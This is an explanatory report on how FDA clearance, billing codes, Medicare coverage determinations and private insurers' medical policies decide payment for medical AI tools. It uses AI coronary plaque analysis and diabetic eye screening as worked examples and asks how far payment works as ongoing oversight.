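# Insurance Reimbursement as Oversight of Medical AI

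## Regulators, insurers and the route from approval to payment

Medical AI tools are programs that analyse patient data, most often a scan or a photograph, and report a finding, a measurement or a risk. Before a tool comes into wide use, a device regulator has to allow its maker to sell it, and then someone has to pay for it. Usually this is not the patient but a payer, meaning a public programme, national health service or private insurer that covers the cost of patients' care.

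Payers often want evidence that the regulator did not require. Some health policy writers therefore treat insurance payment as a second check on medical AI, one that might continue after hospitals start using a tool. Whether payment can serve this purpose depends on what payers decide and what they know when they decide it.

In the United States, a new AI test is subject to four decisions, and a favorable decision at one stage does not guarantee one at the next.

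| Decision | Who takes it | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to sell | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Is the device safe and effective enough to go on sale? |
| Billing code | Mostly the American Medical Association (AMA) | Is this a distinct service, and under what number should clinicians claim for it? |
| Coverage | Each payer | Is the service eligible for payment, and for which patients? |
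| Price | Each payer | How much, and as a separate sum or inside a larger one? |

LumineticsCore, a Digital Diagnostics program that examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes, shows that these decisions can come years apart. *Paying for software technologies in Medicare* (2024), a chapter by MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, describes the program's payment history. Medicare, the public insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people, began paying for the test in hospital outpatient clinics in 2018. At first it included the cost in its payment for other services at the same visit, and in 2021 it began paying these clinics separately for the test. For doctors' offices, regional contractors set the amount until 2022, when the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, set a national rate. By 2024 Medicare paid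 hospital clinics $58 for the test and doctors' offices $41.

### Permission to sell

The FDA regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device. Most AI reaches the market by the 510(k) route, in which the maker of a low- or moderate-risk device shows that it is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already on sale. The maker can get FDA clearance this way without running a clinical trial. The De Novo route is for low- and moderate-risk devices that have no predicate, and the FDA may ask for clinical data showing that their benefits outweigh their risks. High-risk devices need premarket approval, the strictest route, which requires enough clinical data to demonstrate safety and effectiveness. A device on any of these routes can also hold breakthrough designation if it offers more effective diagnosis or treatment of a life-threatening or irreversibly debilitating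 disease and meets one further condition, such as having no approved alternative. LumineticsCore had this designation with a De Novo authorisation, and EchoGo Heart Failure, which looks for a form of heart failure in ultrasound images, had it with a 510(k) clearance.

In *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, Alshahrani (2026) found that of all 1,614 entries on the FDA's public list of AI devices up to June 2026, 1,553 (96.2%) were 510(k) clearances, 40 were De Novo grants and 21 were premarket approvals. The De Novo grants are few but important, because each one creates a category that later devices can join by showing equivalence. In 2018 the FDA granted one for software that alerts stroke teams to a suspected blocked artery in the brain, and it has since issued 85 further clearances under the same product code to 27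 groups of manufacturers.

A 510(k) review is a substantive check. In April 2026 the FDA refused a petition from the AI company Harrison.ai to exempt four types of radiology software from the review under certain conditions. Carey reported in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* that the agency had looked back over several years of submissions under one product code for computer-aided detection and diagnosis. It had put every submission on hold at some point, each time for reasons that included faults in the performance testing or its results. Many of the submissions came from makers who already had a similar product on the market. The review does not require proof that patients fare better, and *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* gives the resulting tally in its title.

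### A number to bill under

American payers process claims by computer, which requires a code for each service. Most codes come from Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), which the American Medical Association (AMA) maintains and revises every year. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) also issues some codes.

CPT codes for new technology fall into two classes. Category I codes are permanent. The AMA's *Criteria for CPT® codes* requires that any device involved have its FDA clearance or approval, that many clinicians across the country already perform the service about as often as its purpose implies, and that published literature document that it works. Category III codes are temporary and cover emerging technology. They require only that clinicians have used the service on people and that the application have support from a specialist adviser, peer-reviewed literature on the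 service's actual or potential efficacy, or a study in progress.

Small companies struggle to qualify for a permanent code because it requires wide use, which is hard to achieve without payment, and payment is hard to get without a code. Category III codes exist partly to solve this problem by letting payers and researchers count uses of a service and gather results. Most AI services start with one of these codes, but it does not guarantee payment. UnitedHealthcare's *Category III CPT Codes*, a policy document from one of the largest American insurers, states that such a code does not establish a service as safe or effective. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *A changing paradigm of procedure coding for software-based services*, writes that payers at first broadly rejected Category III services as experimental and changed their minds only after years of lobbying. The firm sees the same danger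 in a separate code set that an AMA committee has proposed for AI services.

The AMA also sorts AI services by how much of the clinician's work the software does. The taxonomy, which it published in 2022 as Appendix S to the code set, has three classes:

- **Assistive** software detects something relevant and leaves the reading to the clinician. A program that marks a suspicious spot on a scan is the plain case.
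- **Augmentative** software produces a new measurement or score that the clinician then uses, such as a risk of lung cancer computed from a CT scan.
- **Autonomous** software interprets the data and reaches a conclusion with no clinician involved at that point, as LumineticsCore does.

In May 2026, the AMA's coding panel tightened the definitions in *CPT Appendix S*. Under the revision, an augmentative output must be more than a sum or average of its inputs. If the output matches a measure clinicians already use, the maker should show that the two are equivalent. If it is new, the maker should validate its effect on how doctors manage patients. This last standard goes beyond accuracy, and a panel that defines billing terms sets it before any payer has looked at the tool.

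Autonomous software has three levels. At level I, the program recommends a diagnosis or treatment, and a clinician accepts or rejects it. At level II, the program must give a clinician a reasonable chance to stop it before it acts, for instance through an alert. At level III, the program starts treatment by itself and continues unless somebody intervenes, and a doctor reviews its performance, typically over many such actions.

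### Who pays

Coverage is a payer's decision that a service is eligible for payment, and it is separate from the price. Americans get insurance from several kinds of payer, each with its own rules. Medicare has the most influence. By law it pays only for care that is "reasonable and necessary", a standard that CMS and its regional contractors apply. Many older Americans choose Medicare Advantage, in which a private company provides their Medicare benefits. These plans must cover what traditional Medicare covers, with narrow exceptions such as hospice care, and may add other benefits. Medicaid insures people with low incomes. The states run it with federal money, so coverage of a new test can differ between states.

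Most people of working age have private insurance, through an employer or a plan they buy themselves. Private insurers do not have to use Medicare's legal test. *Early technology review* explains that they ask whether a service is medically necessary and not experimental, investigational or unproven, though all payers look for evidence of better health in patients. In *Scaling Adoption of Medical AI*, Abramoff, Dai and Zou (2024) observe that commercial payers tend to follow CMS quickly. They cite private claims for AI eye examinations, which began to rise as soon as Medicare started paying for them nationwide. Abramoff is affiliated with Digital Diagnostics, so he is describing his own company's market, but the claims data come from a separate study.

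In a tax-funded system such as Britain's National Health Service (NHS), the state pays for care out of general revenue, and there may be no claim for each test. Health systems in Britain and France frequently leave the decision to buy AI software to individual hospitals or regional authorities, according to *Beyond diagnostic accuracy*, a review of AI in gastroenterology. The situation is similar in the United States for AI that detects polyps during a colonoscopy. Medicare has no general payment for it, so hospitals mostly absorb the cost, and a hospital manager with a budget decides whether the tool is worth having.

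Medicare pays for much care in packages, each a single sum for a whole visit or stay, with nothing extra for the AI tool used in it. MedPAC notes that if a service fits an existing code or package, Medicare may pay for it without an explicit coverage decision. Medicare usually does not pay separately for software, although CMS does so for some programs in hospital outpatient care. In its outpatient payment rules for 2023, the agency introduced the term "software as a service" for algorithm-driven software that helps clinicians assess a patient.

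### Payment as a second check

The argument for treating payers as overseers is that they can judge a tool by a different standard from the regulator's. The FDA asks whether the tool works as its maker describes, or as well as its predicate. This is largely a matter of diagnostic accuracy, meaning how often a test is right. A payer can ask whether using the test improves treatment or health, which is called clinical utility. An accurate program can still lack clinical utility, for example if it finds more small abnormalities that no doctor would treat.

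Venkatesh, Raza and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging reimbursement strategies to guide value-based adoption and utilization of medical AI*, called payment "one of the final checkpoints" for the hundreds of AI systems that the FDA had by then authorised. They thought payers could tie payment to how well a tool performs across different groups of patients, or pay for a limited trial period while the tool is monitored in use. They noted that payers would lose this influence if hospitals bought AI out of their own budgets. They also saw a risk in tying payment to measured results. CMS once used patients' pain scores in setting hospital payments, and stopped amid concern that hospitals were prescribing more opioids to improve the scores.

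The insurer's check on medical AI is harder to see than the regulator's. The FDA publishes a list of AI devices and summaries of its decisions. Medicare's formal coverage rules are also public, but its contractors can decide coverage claim by claim, and a private insurer's decision may be a line in a policy manual.

Reimbursement also reaches fewer tools than one might expect. Allowing for repeat entries, Alshahrani puts the FDA's list at about 1,195 distinct devices. The agency authorised 335 entries in 2025, up from 18 in 2016. CPT had one AI-related code in 2021, according to the AMA's *CPT Editorial Panel strengthens AI taxonomy to keep pace with tech*. Zhou and Gattinger (2024) reported 16 in *The Evolving Regulatory Paradigm of AI in MedTech*, and the AMA counts 43 in the 2027 edition, which takes effect on 1 January. There are still roughly 28 authorised devices for each code.

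Most of the gap of more than a thousand probably consists of tools that no payer ever had to consider individually, rather than tools that payers rejected. For those tools, the second check never took place. A code describes a service, and several products can share one. About a quarter of the FDA's entries are scanners and other imaging systems with AI inside, which hospitals buy as equipment and whose scans they can bill under ordinary codes. The FDA's list is also incomplete, and it records permission to sell, so some of the devices on it may have few users.

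Even when a payer does consider a tool, a single yes-or-no decision is not enough to count as oversight. The payer would also need a standard for judging the tool, information about it and the power to act, and would have to keep monitoring it.

The standard is a level of performance or benefit that the payer states in advance. "Helps patients" is too vague because it doesn't specify which patients, how much, or compared with what.

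Information means knowing how the tool performs on the people whose care the payer funds, which is hard to establish. Harrison.ai argued in its petition that radiologists would readily notice a change in the software that affected safety, because they look at the same images, but the FDA disagreed. Often nobody knows at the time whether the program, the radiologist or neither is right, and in breast screening it can take a biopsy to tell a true alarm from a false one. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* reports that the agency's reasons for denying the request included the limitations of monitoring after sale. An insurance claim shows that a clinician performed a service, but ordinarily not whether the software's answer was correct.

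Payers have power over medical AI. Abramoff and colleagues give the example of Pear Therapeutics, which made software for treating patients and went bankrupt in 2023 for lack of reimbursement, despite several FDA authorisations and ample evidence of better outcomes. But a refusal to pay need not reflect a judgement of the product. MedPAC explains that Medicare generally did not cover this kind of software because the Medicare statute had no benefit category for it. Payers also have little to withhold when a packaged payment covers the AI, because they owe the same sum whether or not the hospital uses it.

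Unlike most of what insurers buy, AI needs continuing attention. A tool's accuracy can change after deployment because of changes in the patients, equipment, clinical practice or software, a problem known as performance drift. The FDA now lets makers agree on a plan for future modifications in advance, so the version a hospital runs this year may differ from the one tested in the trials the payer relied on. The payer would have to re-evaluate the tool to find out whether it still works as well.

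## How Medicare decides whether to cover an AI test

Medicare considers the law before the medical evidence. CMS's *Medicare Coverage of Items and Services* gives three conditions for payment. The service must fall within a benefit category, which is a kind of care that Congress has written into the Medicare statute. The statute must not specifically exclude the service, as it does hearing aids. Finally, the service must be "reasonable and necessary". A device also needs FDA permission to be sold.

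### Benefit categories

The categories are broad and include inpatient hospital care, outpatient services and durable medical equipment, which patients use at home. Software has no category of its own, so the maker of an AI tool has to fit it into one of the others. Programs that analyse scans usually fit, because a clinician orders the analysis to diagnose a patient. Treatment apps on a patient's phone generally do not, according to MedPAC, because they do not meet Medicare's definition of durable medical equipment. Evidence plays no part at this stage, so an app can fail even if good trials support it.

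Medicare needs a specific legal basis to cover screening, which means testing people without symptoms, because the statute's general wording covers only "the diagnosis or treatment of illness or injury". Congress has widened the categories over time, and a 2008 law let Medicare add selected preventive services. Without such a basis, Medicare may pay for an AI program when a doctor uses it on a patient with chest pain, but not on a patient without symptoms.

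### The "reasonable and necessary" test

Evidence matters for the third condition, that a service be reasonable and necessary. Neither the statute nor the regulations list every service that meets it. According to MedPAC, CMS considers a service reasonable and necessary if it is safe and effective, not experimental or investigational, and appropriate for Medicare's beneficiaries. These criteria set no minimum accuracy for a diagnostic program and no minimum gain in health, so whoever applies them has to decide how much evidence is enough. The last criterion can matter for AI because a maker may have tested its program on patients younger than most beneficiaries.

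Medicare does not have to compare a service with the alternatives, and it has no explicit authority to weigh benefit against cost. A reviewer can therefore find an AI analysis effective without asking whether a cheaper test would work as well.

When Medicare explicitly decides whether to cover a new test, CMS decides for the whole country, a regional contractor decides for its own area, or the contractor decides claim by claim.

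### National determinations

A national coverage determination binds every contractor and the judges who hear Medicare appeals. It settles whether Medicare covers a service, but does not set the billing code or the price. An outside party can request a determination, or CMS staff can open a review themselves.

Under CMS's *National Coverage Determination Process & Timeline*, a requester must name the benefit category that applies and justify the choice, supply supporting evidence, explain how the service would benefit the Medicare population, and describe the service's design, purpose and method of use. When CMS has many requests at once, it prioritizes them based on their potential impact on the program and its patients, and on the staff available.

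Once CMS accepts a request and posts a public notice, it has six months to publish a proposed decision, or nine if it commissions an outside technology assessment or calls a meeting of its advisory committee. A technology assessment is a systematic review of the research. CMS may send one outside the agency if there is little evidence, experts disagree, or its own staff lack the expertise. The committee hears public testimony, judges the strength of the evidence and makes recommendations, but CMS makes the decision.

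The public has 30 days to comment on the proposal. CMS must publish its final decision within 60 days after that, and the decision takes effect immediately. The process generally takes nine to twelve months from acceptance to decision.

CMS can cover the service without restriction, limit coverage to certain patients or facilities, refuse it, or leave the decision to the contractors. It can also pay on condition that patients' data go into an approved study, an arrangement called coverage with evidence development. To reopen a decision, the requester must either present evidence that CMS did not consider, with a sound reason to think it could change the outcome, or make a plausible case that CMS materially misinterpreted the evidence it had.

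### Local determinations and single claims

Most Medicare coverage decisions are local. Seven Medicare Administrative Contractors, companies that process claims for CMS, each serve a region. A contractor can write a local coverage determination where no national one exists, or to supplement a national one. Its medical directors apply the same "reasonable and necessary" standard as CMS, but their decision applies only in that contractor's region.

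Coverage can therefore change at a state border. Noridian, the contractor for California and several other places, recorded an example in *Multiple Local Coverage Determinations (LCDs) Open Public Meeting* (2024). Eileen Moynihan said at the meeting that the contractors had formed a joint group on Botox injections after people complained that each had slightly different rules on doses and frequency.

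CMS rewrote the local procedure in 2019, after Congress called for more openness. A person or company with an interest in the region can now request a determination. The contractor can put the evidence to an advisory committee of doctors, other health professionals and at least one patient representative, which meets in public. If the contractor goes ahead, it publishes a proposal with a summary of the evidence and its reasons, presents it at an open meeting and takes comments. Its replies to the comments stay online permanently with the final version.

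A proposed local determination lapses if the contractor does not finalize it within a year of posting it. This deadline does not limit how long the contractor can take to post the proposal. A local determination can be reopened on the same grounds as a national one, and if the request is valid, the contractor must repeat the whole procedure.

When there is no national or local coverage determination, the contractor decides claim by claim. CMS describes this as an individual review to ensure that the claim meets all requirements before payment. But MedPAC notes that Medicare's payment systems are "highly automated", and a claim includes codes but no studies of the software. The contractor holds no comment period and publishes no assessment of the evidence. A hospital can appeal a refusal, but the appeal covers only that claim.

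### AI plaque analysis: the request and the evidence

AI analysis of plaque in the coronary arteries, which supply the heart muscle, went through the whole local procedure. Some patients with chest pain get a CT scan of these arteries. The person reading the scan looks mainly for stenosis, or narrowing. The AI software uses the same scan to measure the volume and type of plaque, the deposits in the artery walls. Arash Nayeri, a cardiologist at Cedars-Sinai, told Noridian's meeting that this might help because most cardiac events happen to people whose arteries are not obstructed, and stress tests can detect only obstruction.

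Cleerly, one of the makers, asked for a local determination in February 2023. The company is in Colorado, where Novitas is the Medicare contractor, according to *MolDx MACS Draft Non-MolDx LCD* (2024), a post on the policy blog Discoveries in Health Policy. Novitas took no part in the review that followed.

Five other Medicare contractors held a joint meeting with a panel of experts on 25 May 2023. They wanted advice on the strength of the published evidence and help defining "meaningful and measurable patient outcomes", according to CGS Administrators' *Multi-Jurisdictional Non-Invasive Technology for Coronary Artery Plaque Analysis CAC Meeting* (2023). The panel had no say in the coverage decision.

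The contractors' written questions, in Noridian's *Coronary Computed Tomography Angiography Derived Coronary Plaque Analysis*, show what they doubted:

- whether there was enough evidence to make the software part of standard practice
- whether it changed how doctors treat patients, and in what way
- whether it missed narrowings that an invasive angiogram, an X-ray taken with a tube threaded into the arteries, would have found
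- whether some accuracy studies were a fair test, given that they compared the software with only two angiogram views
- how accurate it was in patients with widespread disease, such as people with diabetes
- whether using it on people with a family history of heart disease would amount to screening

The questions came with a reading list of twelve papers. Several compared the software with expert readers or other heart tests. Others used data from large trials of CT scanning to show that certain kinds of plaque predict heart attacks. None randomly assigned patients to have the AI analysis or go without it and then counted heart attacks.

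### The contractors' first position

The five contractors published their drafts at the end of May 2024, 15 months after the request. They proposed to cover the analysis for patients with acute chest pain and no known coronary artery disease, provided that tests had not shown a heart attack or an imminent one. The patient also had to be at intermediate risk or have a scan showing roughly 25% to 69% narrowing. That range corresponds to grades 2 and 3 on CAD-RADS, a standard scale that runs from 0 for clear arteries to 5 for a complete blockage.

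Barry Whites, who presented the draft for Noridian, called it "somewhat of a narrow policy" and attributed its narrowness to the evidence. He said that measuring plaque had improved diagnosis and risk prediction beyond the scan alone, and that chest pain guidelines strongly supported assessing plaque in this group. He expected the contractors to add other groups as more studies came in.

The draft's wording closely follows one recommendation in the 2021 American guideline on chest pain, which the contractors had quoted to their panel. The recommendation covers intermediate-risk patients with acute chest pain, no known coronary disease and a negative or inconclusive evaluation for a heart attack. It describes the CT scan as useful for ruling out plaque and obstruction, and does not mention AI analysis of the scan. The contractors appear to have relied on a recommendation for the scan when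 they chose which patients should get the software.

The same guideline may explain why the draft left out stable chest pain, which recurs predictably. For patients with this kind of pain, the guideline favored CT scans in those under 65 and stress tests in those over 65, who make up most of Medicare's patients.

### What changed after public comment

Four people spoke about the plaque software at Noridian's meeting on 27 June 2024, and all of them wanted wider coverage. Two were cardiologists from Los Angeles hospitals, one was the chief medical officer of HeartFlow, which sells a competing plaque program, and one represented the Society of Cardiovascular Computed Tomography.

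All four asked the contractors to include stable chest pain. Matthew Budoff, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that most of the research came from such patients. He cited SCOT-HEART, a trial in over 4,000 people with stable chest pain, in which patients who got the CT scan had 41% fewer fatal and non-fatal heart attacks. The trial tested the scan, not AI analysis of it.

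The speakers also asked for coverage of more grades of narrowing. Their main evidence was DECODE, a study of 100 patients. Doctors made a treatment plan from the ordinary scan report, then changed it for 66% of patients after seeing the AI analysis. Campbell Rogers of HeartFlow said the plan changed for 40% of patients with grade 1 and 94% of those with grade 4. DECODE is evidence that doctors act on the software's results, but it does not show whether the new plans were better for patients.

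Four contractors published final determinations in October 2024, effective from 24 November. They were CGS, National Government Services, Palmetto and Wisconsin Physicians Service (Cardiac Interventions Today, *CMS Updates Coverage for AI Coronary Plaque Analysis*, 2024). On 4 November, Noridian gave notice of a fifth determination, effective from 8 December. The contractors had accepted two of the requests (American College of Radiology, *Medicare Contractors Release Final LCDs on Artificial Intelligence-Enabled CT Technology*, 2024).

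| Condition | Draft, May 2024 | Final, late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | Acute chest pain | Acute or stable chest pain |
| History | No known coronary artery disease | No known coronary artery disease |
| Earlier tests | Negative or inconclusive for a current or imminent heart attack | Negative or inconclusive for a current or imminent heart attack |
| CT scan result | Intermediate risk, or grade 2 or 3 | Intermediate risk, or grade 1, 2 or 3 |

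Cleerly's published coverage terms also list uses that Medicare considers not reasonable or necessary, including screening, tracking known disease over time, and analysing a scan that shows no plaque. Medicare does not cover the software alongside an invasive angiogram, within 30 days of a heart attack, or when the narrowing exceeds 70%.

That last exclusion kept out grade 4, even though DECODE had found the largest share of changed plans there. The contractors evidently did not consider a change of plan enough to justify coverage. They may have thought that such severe narrowing already gives doctors enough reason to treat the patient intensively, regardless of the plaque measurement.

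The determinations also address how doctors use the software. Cardiovascular Business' *CMS updates Medicare coverage for AI-powered coronary plaque assessments* quotes a requirement that the software is "not intended to replace the skill and judgement" of a qualified practitioner. Users must be trained in the software's functions, capabilities and limitations.

### The position since 2025

By early 2025, five of the seven contractors covered plaque analysis under written rules. The other two, Novitas and First Coast, were deciding case by case. They had done the same for HeartFlow's earlier software, which estimates blood flow from the CT scan, according to AuntMinnie's *More Medicare patients to be covered for Heartflow Analysis*.

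The AMA approved a permanent billing code for the service in October 2024, the same month as the first final determinations. The code replaced the temporary ones in January 2026. Medicare now pays about $950 for an analysis in a hospital outpatient clinic. In 2026, Cleerly was still giving its customers the conditions and exclusions above, and Excellus BCBS, a private insurer, had adopted nearly the same ones.

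AuntMinnie's *CMS finalizes Medicare reimbursement for Caristo's coronary plaque analysis* describes a later program that Medicare pays for under the same code. In November 2026, Hall reported in *FDA Clears CCTA-Based AI Software for Facilitating Management of Coronary Artery Disease* that another program, Syngo.CT Coronary Cockpit, had received 510(k) clearance.

The code and the local determinations are not limited to one manufacturer. The conditions in Cleerly's summary cover the patient, the symptoms and the scan, but set no minimum accuracy for the software. A new manufacturer can therefore benefit from a review that relied largely on studies of its competitors' software and of the scan itself. The FDA will have checked that the new product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, but not that doctors using it make the same decisions.

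### Coverage rules as oversight

The contractors tied payment for plaque analysis to the type of chest pain, the grade of narrowing and the time since any heart attack, none of which were conditions of Cleerly's FDA clearance. Doctors can still use the software on other patients, but Medicare's rules do not allow payment. The exclusion of screening may be the most important limit. Cardiovascular Business' *Reimbursement expected to drive implementation of CCTA, coronary plaque analysis* reports that experts expect heart CT to become a way of finding plaque decades before symptoms appear, which would mean a far larger market.

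These conditions are harder to enforce than to write because a claim reduces the grade of narrowing and the description of the pain to codes, leaving the details in the patient's medical record. Auditors can ask for the record. CMS's *0162-Computerized Tomography Coronary Angiography*, an audit topic on the medical necessity of the underlying scan, cites the contractors' local determinations among its references. This kind of audit can identify patients who should not have had the test, but it is not designed to detect incorrect plaque measurements.

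The timing also weakens the case for coverage review as a safeguard. MedPAC records that Medicare began paying hospital outpatient clinics separately for Cleerly's analysis in 2022, before the company had asked for a coverage determination. The first determination took effect more than two years later. Until the draft determinations appeared in May 2024, hospitals could be paid for using the software even though the contractors had not published an assessment of the evidence. Hospitals in the Novitas and First Coast regions could still be paid without a written determination after the other five contractors had finished theirs.

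Most AI tools never receive a written coverage determination. MedPAC's chapter lists ten software services that Medicare covered in 2024, with uses including diagnosing concussion and predicting lung cancer. According to the chapter, Medicare covered them because each had a billing code and fit an existing benefit category. Medicare can start paying on that basis without examining whether the software helps patients. It usually includes tools without their own code in a packaged payment.

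Even a written determination is a judgement made at one time. A draft expires after a year, but a final determination has no expiry date. The final terms for plaque analysis do not require makers to report how later versions of their software perform. Moynihan told Noridian's meeting that local determinations are "living documents" because contractors can reconsider them in light of new research, but someone has to bring that research forward. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to do so when it supports wider coverage. A contractor that wanted to narrow the terms would probably have to find the evidence itself.

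## How private insurers decide, and what gets paid in practice

Private insurers publish their coverage rules as medical policies, which set out the uses of a test or treatment that the insurer will pay for. They usually review these policies every year, whereas a Medicare contractor's final determination can remain in force until someone asks for a change. Univera Healthcare's *Cardiac Computed Tomography (CCT)/Coronary Computed Tomographic Angiography (CCTA)* (2026), the heart CT policy of a New York insurer, took effect on 15 October 2026 and is due for review in June 2027.

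### Writing a medical policy

An insurer's review often starts with a new billing code. Requests from makers or doctors, new guidelines and a rise in claims can also prompt one. In a July 2026 bulletin, UnitedHealthcare added a batch of new temporary codes to its general policy on Category III services, so an AI tool with such a code may fall under a blanket rule before the insurer has examined it individually.

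Insurers review the evidence themselves, buy criteria, or do both. Kaiser Permanente's *Cardiac CT, Coronary CT Angiography, Calcium Scoring and CT Fractional Flow Reserve*, a policy of its health plan in Washington State, includes past findings of an in-house Medical Technology Assessment Committee. In 2002 the committee considered ultrafast CT, an early heart scan. A literature search found 39 articles, many of them reviews and opinion pieces, but no study of the scan as a screening test. The committee appraised three studies and concluded that the scan did not meet the plan's criteria. Two years later it noted that none of the observational studies in people without symptoms had examined whether finding calcium in their arteries changed their treatment or improved their health.

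For ordinary CT scans of the coronary arteries, Kaiser Permanente uses criteria from MCG, a company that sells them to insurers. The criteria are proprietary, so Kaiser cannot publish them, but a doctor whose patient is under review can ask for a copy.

Assessment firms such as ECRI and Hayes sell reviews of individual technologies, and the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association supplies reviews to its member plans. For scans, many insurers hire a benefit manager, a company that writes criteria and checks doctors' requests against them. Radiologists, cardiologists, internists and nurses helped develop the criteria of one such company, Evolent (2026), which reviews them yearly after searching for established guidelines and accepted imaging practices. Few guidelines or accepted practices will include a new AI tool, even if its trials went well.

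A committee, usually mostly doctors, then approves the policy, which labels each use of the test. "Medically necessary" means the insurer will pay if the patient meets the listed conditions. "Experimental", "investigational" and "unproven" all mean the insurer finds the evidence insufficient. An insurer can also refuse a tool as "not medically necessary" because of what the tool does.

Aetna's *Cardiac Computed Tomography (CT), Coronary CT Angiography, Calcium Scoring* contains both kinds of refusal. Aetna considers CaRi-Heart, which estimates cardiac risk from the fat around the arteries, experimental. It considers Nanox.AI's HealthCCSng, which looks for signs of heart disease on chest CT scans, not medically necessary because it helps prioritise scans but adds no diagnostic information. A good trial might change Aetna's mind about CaRi-Heart, but Nanox.AI would probably have to change what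 HealthCCSng does.

Private insurers don't have to follow Medicare's public procedure, so they can revise a policy quickly. Cigna's *February 2026 Policy Updates* (2026) gave a month's notice of new wording on the digital analysis of brain-wave recordings. Carelon's *Clinical Appropriateness Guidelines Updates Effective September 19, 2026* (2026) came from the benefit manager's annual review, and a Blue Cross plan in Vermont notified its doctors of the changes about three months in advance.

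Insurers can keep a policy in force for years by reviewing it annually. Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Kansas' *Coronary Computed Tomography Angiography with Selective Noninvasive Fractional Flow Reserve* (2017), on software that estimates blood flow from a heart CT scan, has been in force for nine years, and the plan last reviewed it in September 2026. Evolent and Univera Healthcare base their criteria on published literature and guidelines. If software started to fail at particular hospitals, these reviews would reveal the problem only after someone had published it.

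### Where Medicare's rules bind private companies

Medicare Advantage plans must follow Medicare's national and local coverage determinations and may apply their own criteria only where Medicare has none. UnitedHealthcare's *Omnibus Codes* (2026), a policy for its Medicare Advantage members, lists whether national or local Medicare criteria exist for each billing code. For an automated hearing test with neither, the company refers to its commercial policy and treats the test as not reasonable and necessary. Its Medicare Advantage policy on Category III codes works the same way. Most AI tools never receive a written Medicare determination, so a private insurer's judgement can decide coverage for people on Medicare too.

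Other private plans can disagree with Medicare, as Kaiser Permanente does on AI analysis of coronary plaque. Kaiser applies Medicare's local coverage determination to its Medicare members. For everyone else, it finds insufficient evidence that the analysis is as safe as standard services or leads to better long-term outcomes. It could therefore refuse to pay for a patient aged 64 but pay a year later, once the patient is on Medicare, even if the evidence hasn't changed. Kaiser reached this conclusion under the earlier, temporary billing codes.

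### The same tests under different policies

Most of the largest insurers have followed Medicare in covering AI analysis of coronary plaque. In July 2025 EviCore, a benefit manager, recommended coverage from 1 October for patients who met criteria in line with Medicare's local determinations, according to a Cleerly announcement (Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology, 2025). By August UnitedHealthcare had aligned its guidelines with EviCore's, according to an announcement by the software maker Elucid (*Elucid's Image Plaque Analysis Software Now Covered by United Healthcare*, Diagnostic and Interventional Cardiology, 2025). In September Cigna, which uses EviCore, announced coverage for more than 16 million members (*Cigna Expands Coverage for Coronary Plaque AI Analysis, Extending Access to Millions*, Applied Radiology, 2025). *Aetna covers AI-powered coronary plaque assessments, joining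 other major insurers* (Cardiovascular Business) reports that Aetna and Humana also cover the analysis.

Coverage took effect less than three months after EviCore's recommendation. Medicare's contractors had taken 21 months from Cleerly's request to issue their first determinations, but they had to work out the criteria, which EviCore could then adopt. The agreement among insurers is weaker evidence than independent decisions would be, because at least two of them relied on the same benefit manager, which had followed Medicare. Those insurers would have repeated any mistake the contractors made.

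Aetna's *Retinopathy Telescreening Systems* and the policies of two Blue Cross Blue Shield plans address AI that screens for diabetic eye disease. BlueCross BlueShield of Tennessee's *Retinal Telescreening for Diabetic Retinopathy* and the policy of Triple-S, an insurer in Puerto Rico, describe the covered service in almost identical words and give the same two programs as examples. The two plans probably worked from a shared template.

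| Test | Insurer | Covered for | Evidence gap the insurer names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plaque analysis | Aetna | Acute or stable chest pain, no known coronary disease, and intermediate risk or grade 1 to 3 narrowing | Effectiveness not established for other uses |
| Plaque analysis | Univera Healthcare | The same patients; not for screening or tracking disease | None for these patients |
| Plaque analysis | Kaiser Permanente, non-Medicare members | Nobody | Safety and long-term outcomes against standard care |
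| Blood-flow estimate from CT | Aetna | Coronary disease of uncertain effect on blood flow, or an inconclusive scan | Effectiveness not established for other uses |
| Blood-flow estimate from CT | Univera Healthcare | Coronary disease of uncertain effect on a recent scan | None for these patients |
| Blood-flow estimate from CT | Kaiser Permanente, non-Medicare members | Symptoms of poor blood supply, a scan in the past 90 days, and a 40% to 90% narrowing of uncertain effect in a main artery | None for these patients |
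| AI screening for diabetic eye disease | Aetna | People with diabetes | Clinical value in following known disease; effectiveness of AI in premature babies |
| AI screening for diabetic eye disease | Triple-S | People with diabetes, using FDA-approved software | None; evidence "sufficient" |

Kaiser Permanente and Univera Healthcare broadly agree on the blood-flow software, but Kaiser Permanente's conditions are much tighter. They reach opposite decisions on plaque analysis. Kaiser Permanente gives its reason in one sentence and cites no study of the software there. Univera Healthcare cites DECODE, which recorded changes in treatment plans but not long-term outcomes. The two insurers could therefore agree on what DECODE found and still disagree about whether to pay for the analysis.

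Univera Healthcare also summarises a randomised trial of the underlying scan in 1,748 people with a suspected heart attack or unstable angina. Within a year, 5.8% of those who had an early scan died or had a heart attack, compared with 6.1% of those who had standard care. The investigators concluded that the findings did not support routine early scanning in these patients. The trial does not directly contradict Univera's policy, which covers plaque analysis only after other tests for an acute heart problem have come back negative or inconclusive. But it is a reason not to assume that a more detailed picture of the arteries will prevent heart attacks.

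Aetna covers software that measures plaque but lists CT angiography for the "evaluation of atherosclerotic burden" as experimental. These positions are compatible if Aetna means to pay for the measurement only when a doctor ordered the scan for another reason, but Aetna does not explain this in the policy.

The published criteria show only that insurers will pay for the analysis for certain patients. Makers of the software infer more from these decisions. James Min, Cleerly's founder, told Cardiovascular Business that insurers now recognise that the analysis "delivers better patient outcomes while reducing costs".

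### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetic retinopathy is retinal damage that can threaten sight before the patient notices anything, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations. Many miss them. *IDx-DR for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (Savoy, 2020) describes LumineticsCore under its earlier name, IDx-DR. The program works with an automated retinal camera and is meant for adults aged 22 and over. A primary care clinic can take the photographs and get a result during the visit without an eye specialist.

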